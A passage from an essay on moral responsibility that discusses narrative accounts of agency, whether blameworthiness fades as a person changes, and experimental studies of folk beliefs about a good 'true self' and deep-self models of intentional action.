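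It is harder to say what an ordinary action expresses. Sarah Broadie suggests that when we act, we put forward a view of what sort of person it is good, or at least all right, to be. Fischer objects that weak-willed people don't do this. The dieter, for example, doesn't think it is all right to break a promise for a slice of cake. Fischer turns instead to David Velleman, who imagines two people who each have ten miserable years of marriage followed by ten contented years. One divorces and remarries, while the other's marriage slowly matures. Even if they are equally happy at every moment, the bad years were wasted for the one who divorced but laid the foundation for later happiness for the one who stayed. Fischer concludes that an action is like a sentence in the book of a person's life, whose meaning depends partly on the other sentences. Unlike deep-self theorists, he doesn't need to find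 a favoured part of the mind for the action to express.

People who act under coercion or manipulation also add to the story of their lives, so Fischer requires the self-expression to be free, meaning only that nothing in the process that actually led to the action undermined the person's freedom. Jones₄ meets this requirement because Black did nothing, even though Jones₄ could not have acted otherwise. If free self-expression is what we value, guidance control is enough, and we have no reason to require the ability to act otherwise as well.

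Fischer admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and that he can't fully explain what self-expression is or why we value it. A manipulated person's life also has a story, so it is mostly the requirement of freedom that distinguishes responsible people from others.

The comparison with a book might suggest that Ruth should have waited until the end of Tom's life before resenting his remark. Fischer replies that actions have several layers of meaning. Ruth resents the ill will in the remark, which was there from the start, whereas the remark's place in a story helps to explain why we value acting responsibly. This is a good reply, but it means that Ruth can blame Tom without knowing what sort of story his life makes. Fischer has explained why responsible action is valuable without adding another test that an action must pass.

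### Understanding stories

In *Narrative Capacity and Moral Responsibility*, Griffith (2019) gives stories a more practical role, treating the ability to understand and tell them as a skill that helps people become fully responsible by making them more sensitive to reasons. In a short summary of the paper, Griffith (2020) explains that the skill involves understanding how events affect one another's meaning.

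Suppose a six-year-old boy takes his grandfather's watch apart. He knows he shouldn't break things. He also knows that the watch was a present from his grandmother and that she has died, but he doesn't put these facts together, so he misses the strongest reason to leave the watch alone.

If Griffith is right, a lack of narrative skill can reduce blame, because someone who can't connect events in this way will miss some reasons and underrate others. An adult who never had the chance to learn the skill may therefore have a partial excuse, as the boy does. But the excuse doesn't cover reasons that people can recognize without a story, such as the reason not to kick a stranger.

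Stories can also make people worse at responding to reasons. When Alan bought whisky after eleven days without a drink, he may have been telling himself a story in which a hard struggle ends with a reward. So the skill must include recognising which stories are good, and that makes it hard to distinguish from good judgement in general.

### People who have no story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they must do so to live well. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of the self they are now as having existed in the distant past and continuing into the distant future. People who don't think of themselves this way are Episodic, and he says he is one of them. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up toward him. He knows that this happened to the same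 human being, but he has no sense that it happened to the self who is now remembering it.

He also has no interest in what he has made of his life, and he denies that this makes him irresponsible. The past can shape people without their thinking about it, just as years of practice shape a musician's playing. People who tell stories about their lives often falsify them without realising it, though he doesn't think they have to.

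His evidence is mostly his own experience and his impression of writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf, so it can't show how common Episodic people are. But even one such person would refute the claim that everyone experiences life as a story. *Spectator to One's Own Life* argues that an Episodic life would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Schechtman, in *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, holds that we can be accountable only if our life stories make sense to the people around us.

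These criticisms are unfair to Galen Strawson, who accepts that his past has a special moral relevance to him. He can keep a promise because he knows he made it, whatever it feels like to remember making it. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) goes further, arguing that people would be responsible for most of their past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds.

The objection doesn't refute Fischer's view, because he says only that the parts of a life affect one another's meaning, not that the person has to notice. But Galen Strawson points out that even dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies, so responsible agents aren't the only ones whose lives would make good stories. The objection doesn't refute Griffith's view either, if that view concerns a skill and not an outlook on one's own life, since an Episodic person can understand why the grandfather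 is upset about his watch. Galen Strawson does warn that if making coffee counts as a narrative because it involves doing things in the right order, the claim that we live by narratives is trivial. Understanding why the grandfather is upset takes more than putting steps in order, but much less than composing the story of one's own life.

### Stories, values and plans

When we say that someone's life hangs together, we may mean that they can tell a story about it, that their values last, or that they keep to their plans. These don't always go together. A con man may tell a gripping story about his life and never keep a promise, while someone else may follow policies of the kind Bratman describes for decades without ever thinking of life as a story. The table shows the effect of lacking each one.

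| What the person lacks | Example | Does this excuse a cruel remark? | Does it excuse a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about their life | Galen Strawson | No | No |
| Lasting values | A man who takes up a new cause every year and drops the old one | No | No, though he may no longer see why it mattered |
| The ability to keep to plans | A man whose brain disorder stops him forming new memories | No | Yes, if he couldn't remember the promise or arrange a reminder |

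Responsibility for something done in a moment requires none of these. Tom only had to be able to see that he was hurting Ruth and to stop for that reason. To reveal anything about him, the remark must also express more than a passing impulse, but the attitude behind it need not be permanent. In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson proposes that a mental state is a person's own if it belongs to a coherent set of states or rests partly on one. A man's values could meet this condition this year and next year even if they changed completely in between.

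Keeping to plans matters more for anything that takes time, such as finishing an essay or staying sober. It would be unfair to hold people to a demand that lasts for weeks if they couldn't stick to a decision from one week to the next. But they only need to be able to stick to it, since someone who breaks a promise out of laziness has no excuse. They also don't need to have lived up to their own ideals, though Flanagan counts failing to do so as part of addiction.

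### Tom changes his mind

Suppose that Tom insulted Ruth at the dinner out of pure spite and was pleased with himself for years. Then most of his friends dropped him, but Ruth was one of the few who still rang, and he slowly came to see what he had been like. Ten years after the dinner, he despises nobody and remembers the remark with horror.

The remark expressed Tom's self at the time. His new values didn't produce it, and he can't truthfully say that it was never really him. But its place in his life has changed. In Fischer's terms, it could have been one more sentence in a story of growing contempt, and it is now part of the story of how he got over his contempt. This change doesn't alter the ill will that Ruth heard.

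Philosophers disagree about whether Tom is still to blame. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018), Khoury and Matheson argue that blameworthiness can fade. They say that if Tom is still to blame simply because he is the same person, then his blameworthiness doesn't depend on what he is like now. You are the same person as the two-year-old you once were because the same living body has continued, or because your memories and attitudes have overlapped from each year to the next. Yet you may share hardly any memories or wishes with that child.

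Khoury and Matheson imagine Leon, a ruthless conquistador who massacres the people of an island at 30 and drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. His character changes gradually until, at 530, he is a moral saint with no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. They conclude that he was to blame for the massacre but no longer is. On their account, people become less blameworthy as the states of mind behind the act disappear. Tom would be less to blame than he was, but still partly to blame if he still had, say, a long memory for slights.

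Clarke's *Still Guilty* (2022) objects that a criminal could then escape blame by taking a pill that he knew would replace his vice with a different one. This seems a serious problem. The account also implies that Hitler is not blameworthy now, since the dead have no states of mind, though Khoury and Matheson accept that he was blameworthy when he was alive. Clarke thinks blameworthiness is permanent, because if Tom is guilty of insulting Ruth, he will always be guilty of it, and to be guilty is to be worthy of blame. The second step is doubtful, because everyone agrees that Tom will always have insulted Ruth, and the dispute is about whether anyone may still blame him for it.

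Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, supports this point with the example of a thief who has apologised, paid compensation, reformed, and made peace with her victim. She owes nothing more and deserves to be trusted, so it is unclear what form of blame would still fit. Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* (2025), answers that someone who has never confronted her about the theft might still fittingly want to tell her what he thinks of it. He adds that reform gives people a reason to forgive, but if it removed all blame, there would be nothing left to forgive. This is a good reason to think that some blame remains until the victim forgives, but weaker evidence that blame lasts for ever.

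Blame might also fade for other reasons. According to Fazeli's dissertation on blame over time, a wrongdoer stops being blameworthy after receiving the harm they deserve. Others think it depends on making amends. Suppose Tom changes completely but never speaks to Ruth. His contempt is gone, and he may have suffered a good deal of guilt, but he still owes her an apology. She could reasonably hold this against him, which suggests that inner change isn't enough. In an abstract for the University of Oxford's *Early Career Work in Progress Seminar* (2026), J. Laing argues that if blameworthiness can change at all, luck will affect almost every case of fitting blame. Tom, for instance, might never have changed if his friends hadn't dropped him.

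Tom can be answerable for the remark even if he deserves much less blame for it. *Answering for the past* (Ramsoomair, 2021) examines Angela Smith's idea of answerability and distinguishes altering one's evaluative character from replacing it. Tom has altered his. He remembers why he despised Ruth and can tell her what he thought then and why he was wrong. Leon's character looks more like a replacement, and asking him to justify the massacre would be like asking a stranger to justify it.

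The Conversation's *How should we judge people for their past moral failings?* uses Red, the reformed murderer in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, as an example of someone who may no longer deserve blame. Red tells the parole board that the young man who committed his crime is long gone, but he also says that he has to live with what that young man did, and he doesn't claim that somebody else committed it.

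It is often hard to tell how much a real person has changed. In 2022, a German court convicted Irmgard Furchner, aged 97, for her part in murders at the Stutthof concentration camp, where she had worked as a secretary in her teens. According to PhilEvents' *Responsibility and the Reactive Attitudes Over Time*, she apologised at her trial and said she regretted her time at the camp. People can regret having been somewhere without rejecting what they did there, so this is weak evidence that she had changed. Even if she had changed completely, the court could still ask her what she had known and why she had stayed.

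## What do experiments show about belief in a true self?

Psychologists have tried to find out what people mean by someone's "true self", the person they are deep down. They have found that people often treat good and bad changes differently. If Tom, after years of despising people, came to see what he had been like, his friends might say that the real Tom had finally come out. If he had started out kind and grown contemptuous, they would be more likely to say that drink or bad company had changed him.

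This true self differs from a philosopher's deep self. Frankfurt defines the deep self as desires about desires, Watson as values, and Sripada as cares, and we can ask whether a particular wish fits each definition. The experimenters ask ordinary people what belongs to someone's true self, and try to infer from the answers what those people have in mind. The results matter to philosophers, who often defend their definitions by appealing to what we would naturally say about a case.

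### Changes for the better

In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked 130 people about characters who had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one, or the reverse. People said whether each change came from the character's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from others, or from neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was for the better. In a second study, 201 people read about changes that liberals and conservatives view differently, and they tended to see the true self in the changes their own side favoured.

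Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, using methods they had fixed in advance. Chambers (2025), in the editor's assessment *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, judged the replication a success. People rated how well different changes reflected the true self on a nine-point scale. Good changes averaged 6.81, bad changes 5.23, and morally neutral changes, such as switching to a different kind of computer, 5.74.

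The political effect was much larger than in the original study. The changes included some that liberals favour, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and some that conservatives favour, such as an atheist becoming religious.

| Who gave the ratings | Changes that liberals favour | Changes that conservatives favour |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

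People still see some bad in the true self. In Lee and Feldman's forced-choice test, people attributed about 68 per cent of good changes and about 54 per cent of bad ones to the true self. The pattern reversed for one character, a boss. About 59 per cent of people thought the boss's true self explained a change for the worse, while only 44 per cent thought it explained a change for the better.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe's third study was about inner conflict. Some people read about a man who wanted to sleep with other men but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but believed, on reflection, that it was perfectly acceptable. Liberals tended to count only the belief that homosexuality was acceptable as part of the man's true self, and conservatives only the belief that it was wrong. If people identified the true self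 with reflection, as Frankfurt and Watson roughly do, they would have counted both beliefs, and if they identified it with feeling, they would have counted neither.

### Still the same person?

Researchers can also find out what people think is central to someone by asking which changes would make him a different person. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols did this in five experiments in *The essential moral self* (2014). For example, participants imagined a man who had lost his memories in an accident but otherwise thought and acted as before, and said whether he was still the same person. Losing honesty or empathy seemed to participants to change someone more than losing memories or preferences did. Gilad Feldman and a colleague successfully repeated the work in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications.

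Real illnesses have a similar effect, according to *The True Self*, a review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages moral capacities, while Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory. Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia were more likely than families of Alzheimer's patients to feel that the patient had changed deep down.

The review also describes studies in which people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia tended to think that the true self was good, as did people who had a low opinion of humanity in general. Hindus in India and Buddhists in Tibetan communities thought moral traits more central to a person than any other mental trait, although Buddhist doctrine denies that there is a self. But people with above-average psychopathy scores didn't rank moral traits first, perhaps because they cared less about morality.

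Strohminger and colleagues also argue that people view their own true selves and other people's in the same flattering way, even though people usually judge themselves more kindly than others. Lee and Feldman's results support only part of this. People rated the average person's true self highly, at 72 out of 100 for goodness, but rated their own at 83.

It is not clear why people believe that the true self is good. They may simply find it comforting to think that everyone is good deep down. But they also think that a rock band or a conference stays more truly itself when it improves than when it gets worse, and comfort probably doesn't explain that. Strohminger and colleagues therefore suspect that people have a more general habit of thinking that things have essences and that these essences are good.

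### Weak-willed assassins

Belief in a good true self may influence other judgements, including praise and blame. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) examined four judgements that seem to depend on whether people approve of what someone does. The table shows three of them. The original scale in the first row is reversed so that higher numbers mean stronger agreement throughout.

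| Statement that people rated | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| A man values what his feelings draw him towards, against his beliefs (54 people, out of 9) | Racial equality: 5.59 | Racial discrimination: 3.37 |
| Someone who feels good and is satisfied with life is happy (161 people, out of 7) | Lives well, for example by caring for her children: 6.25 | Lives badly, for example by using her friends: 5.21 |
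| A man who breaks a resolution is weak-willed (139 people, out of 9) | Had resolved to go on killing or stealing: 2.74 | Had resolved to stop: 5.73 |

The last row doesn't fit well with the usual philosophical account of weakness of will. An assassin who decides he ought to go on killing, and then can't bring himself to do it, acts against his better judgement, just as the dieter does when she eats her second slice of cake. But most people don't call him weak-willed. Newman and colleagues think this is because people believe his true self was against killing all along.

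The fourth judgement concerns actions done from overwhelming emotion. Jack smashes a car window in uncontrollable anger, or gives a homeless man his only jacket out of uncontrollable sympathy. In a 2003 study, David Pizarro and colleagues found that people blamed Jack less for the window than if he had smashed it deliberately, but praised him just as much for the jacket. Newman and colleagues tested this with 327 people. On a nine-point scale, overwhelming emotion reduced blame from 7.93 to 7.24 and praise from 6.96 to 6.66. Only the drop in blame was statistically significant. However, the difference between the two drops was not significant (p = 0.08), so this experiment is weak evidence that people treat praise and blame differently.

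Even if they do, they may not be mistaken. Wolf's Reason View requires the ability to do otherwise for blame but not for praise. Wolf could therefore defend the asymmetry without appealing to a true self, at least if Jack's sympathy made him see a good reason to give the jacket away.

In each experiment, answers about the true self statistically accounted for part of the difference between the good and bad versions. But people might have first decided how much to blame Jack, then described his true self to match. Newman and colleagues therefore told 570 people that a character was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil, then asked them to judge his bad or weak-willed behaviour. People told he was evil blamed him more for impulsive wrongs (by 0.35 standard deviations) and thought him happier in a bad life (0.53). The effects on valuing and weakness of will were much smaller (0.10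 and 0.16). This is better evidence of causation, but the description of the evil character also said that he felt no remorse and pursued evil for the rest of his life, which could make people blame him more whether or not they believed in true selves.

### The chairman and the environment

Before developing his theory of cares, Sripada used the idea of a deep self to explain a different puzzle about ordinary judgements. In 2003, Knobe asked people about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will make money but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the harm and approves the programme. In this case, 82 per cent of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he was just as indifferent, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe concluded that whether people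 think an outcome is good or bad influences whether they think someone brought it about intentionally.

Sripada (2010), in *The Deep Self Model and asymmetries in folk judgments about intentional action*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on moral judgement. On this model, people distinguish the desires and intentions that immediately cause an action from the lasting values and principles behind them, which make up the deep self. They are more willing to call an outcome intentional if it fits those deeper attitudes. The chairman's remark suggests that he thinks the environment isn't worth protecting, an attitude that fits with harming it but not with helping it.

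Sripada and Sara Konrath then asked 240 students whether the chairman had acted intentionally, what his attitude to the environment was, and whether he would do similar things in other situations. They also asked how good the outcome was and how moral the chairman was. Their statistical model suggested that the students' views about his attitudes and likely behaviour, but not their moral views, influenced whether they thought he had acted intentionally.

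Rose, Livengood and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the same data in *Deep trouble for the deep self*. They found that the part of Sripada and Konrath's model that dealt with the chairman's attitudes fitted the data poorly when tested by itself. Sripada and Konrath had started from their own theory and tried only a few modifications, out of almost a million possible arrangements of causes. Rose and colleagues instead used a computer program to search for the arrangement that fitted best. In that arrangement, people first decided that the chairman had acted intentionally and then inferred that he was against the environment. Björnsson later found a similar reversal in judgements about manipulated agents.

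This seriously weakens the evidence for Sripada's model but doesn't refute it, since Sripada and Konrath's full version also fitted the data acceptably. Shepard (2011), in *Normative Judgments, 'Deep Self' Judgments, and Intentional Action*, disputed the other half of their conclusion. Shepard corrected what he saw as problems with their method and found that moral judgements still had a significant influence.

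Cova and Naar ran new experiments in *Testing Sripada's Deep Self Model*. In one, the chairman has fought to protect the environment and asks about a cleaner programme, but when he hears how much money it would lose, he sadly chooses the harmful one. The model seems to predict that people won't call the harm intentional, but 19 of the 25 participants did, even though on average they rated him as slightly in favour of the environment. Sripada could reasonably reply that the choice shows the chairman cares more about profit. But if one regretful choice is enough to reveal a deep attitude, it is hard to find a harmful choice that conflicts with the chooser's deep self.

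Another pair of stories is harder to explain in this way. A chairman has an apple tree cut down to make room for a bigger building, and says that he doesn't care about the tree. In one version, he played in the tree as a child and has always enjoyed looking at it. In the other, it has always annoyed him. Felling the tree fits the attitudes of the annoyed man better. But 78 per cent of the people who read about the man who had enjoyed the tree thought he had it cut down intentionally, compared with 29 per cent of those who read about the annoyed man. The study included only 70 people and needs repeating, but the difference is large and opposite to what the model predicts.

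None of this shows whether Sripada's later theory of responsibility is true. The 2010 model is about how people decide that an action was intentional, whereas the theory of cares is about when an action really is a person's own. People might judge the chairman without thinking about his cares, even if those cares determine whether the action expresses who he is.

### A hopeful phantasm?

Strohminger and colleagues end their review by asking whether the true self exists. They conclude that it is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, and call it "a hopeful phantasm". Someone could turn their reasons into an argument against deep-self theories of responsibility:

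1. What people count as someone's true self depends on their own values.
2. So two observers can agree about everything a man thinks, feels and does, and still disagree about his true self.
3. People also believe in a good true self when all the evidence is against it, as when they say that a thoroughly nasty man is good deep down.
4. So the true self is not a fact about the man that observers could discover.
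5. Whether he is responsible for an action should depend on facts about him, not on who is judging him.
6. So the true self can't make him responsible for anything.

The experiments support the first premise well and the third to some extent, but the fourth doesn't strictly follow. Football supporters tend to see fouls by the other team, but there may still be a fact about whether a player tripped somebody. The sceptic needs to add that there is no fact about the true self for people to be biased about. That is plausible if "true self" works like "true scientist" or "true work of art", phrases that people use partly to express what they value. Two people who disagree about what makes something a true work of art may not be missing any fact about it.

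If so, the argument succeeds against the ordinary idea of a true self. It would be wrong to excuse Tom's manic remark just because his friends, who like him, are sure that he is kind deep down. Clinicians and patients may also need to be careful when they decide which thoughts belong to an illness, since it is tempting to blame the illness for all the bad ones.

It is much less successful against a theory of cares. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both know the man who is attracted to men and thinks this is wrong. They can ask whether he would feel a loss if a pill removed the attraction, or if one removed the belief, and how each affects his moods and plans. The answers might show that he cares about both, or that he mainly cares about pleasing his parents. The observers could accept these answers and still disagree about how he ought to live. They might also prefer different theories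 of the deep self, but they could agree about what each theory implies. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* likewise defines the self in terms of the agent's approval, not an observer's.

The experiments suggest that people can separate questions about a person's feelings and beliefs from questions about his true self. The 54 students who read about racial equality or discrimination gave similar ratings in both versions for how far the man's feelings and his beliefs each drew him towards it. Only their views about his true self and his values differed. People also readily saw the chairman as hostile to the environment. Newman and colleagues suggest that people might say this about his attitudes and still believe in a better self beneath them.

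The third premise threatens a theory of cares more seriously. Sripada allows that people can be wrong about what they care about, so Alan's daughter could insist that he cares more about her than about whisky, no matter what he does. To avoid positing a hidden self of their own, theorists need to say what evidence would show that she was mistaken, such as his never worrying about her when he is sober.

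Some theories deliberately refer to good and bad, as in Wolf's sanity condition and Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people recognise some moral reasons. Observers who disagree about morality may therefore disagree about who meets these conditions, though both theories imply that some of these observers are wrong about what is right. Any theory that mentions moral reasons will have this difficulty, whether or not it appeals to a true self.

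### Huck's mirror image

Although a theory of cares needn't contain the bias, philosophers may have relied on it when choosing their theories. Huck Finn and Frankfurt's unwilling addict both have desires that they think they ought to resist, but Huck's seems truly his own and the addict's seems alien. This may be partly because we approve of helping someone escape from slavery and disapprove of taking drugs.

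The study of racial equality and discrimination checked this by reversing the values. One man, much like Huck, believed in discrimination but sometimes felt drawn towards treating people equally. The other believed in equality but felt drawn towards discrimination. Both wished the feeling would go away. People were more willing to say that the first man's true self drew him towards equality than that the second man's true self drew him towards discrimination.

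On a theory of cares, if Huck's lie to the slave hunters expresses who he is, so does an act of discrimination by a man who sincerely believes in equality, provided that the act comes from a care as deep and lasting as Huck's and not from a passing habit. This result may be unwelcome, but it is a reason to trust the theory more than our first reaction to Huck. It is also closer to what attributionists such as Smith say about prejudice.

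### Counting judgements

Surveys can show that philosophers are wrong about what everyone thinks, as they did when people blamed JoJo, the dictator's son, despite his upbringing. They can also show that a judgement depends on something that the people making it would be embarrassed to mention. But an experiment can't show by itself that this influence is a mistake. The finding about Jack's jacket could be evidence of bias or evidence for Wolf's view of praise, and we need an argument about praise to decide which.

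Surveys are even less help for deciding what a particular person could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates research on ordinary judgements about responsibility from research on how people's minds produce their actions. If nine in ten people said that Alan could have walked past the shop on the day he relapsed, we would learn what they believed about drinkers. Studying his cravings and what he did on other days would be a better way to find out whether he could have.

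Someone who follows P. F. Strawson might object that responsibility does depend on what people think, because it depends on our practice of resenting and forgiving one another. Even on that view, fairness can count against what most people think. It would be unfair to blame two men differently for equally harmful acts only because the person judging them shared one man's politics and so saw a better self behind what he did.
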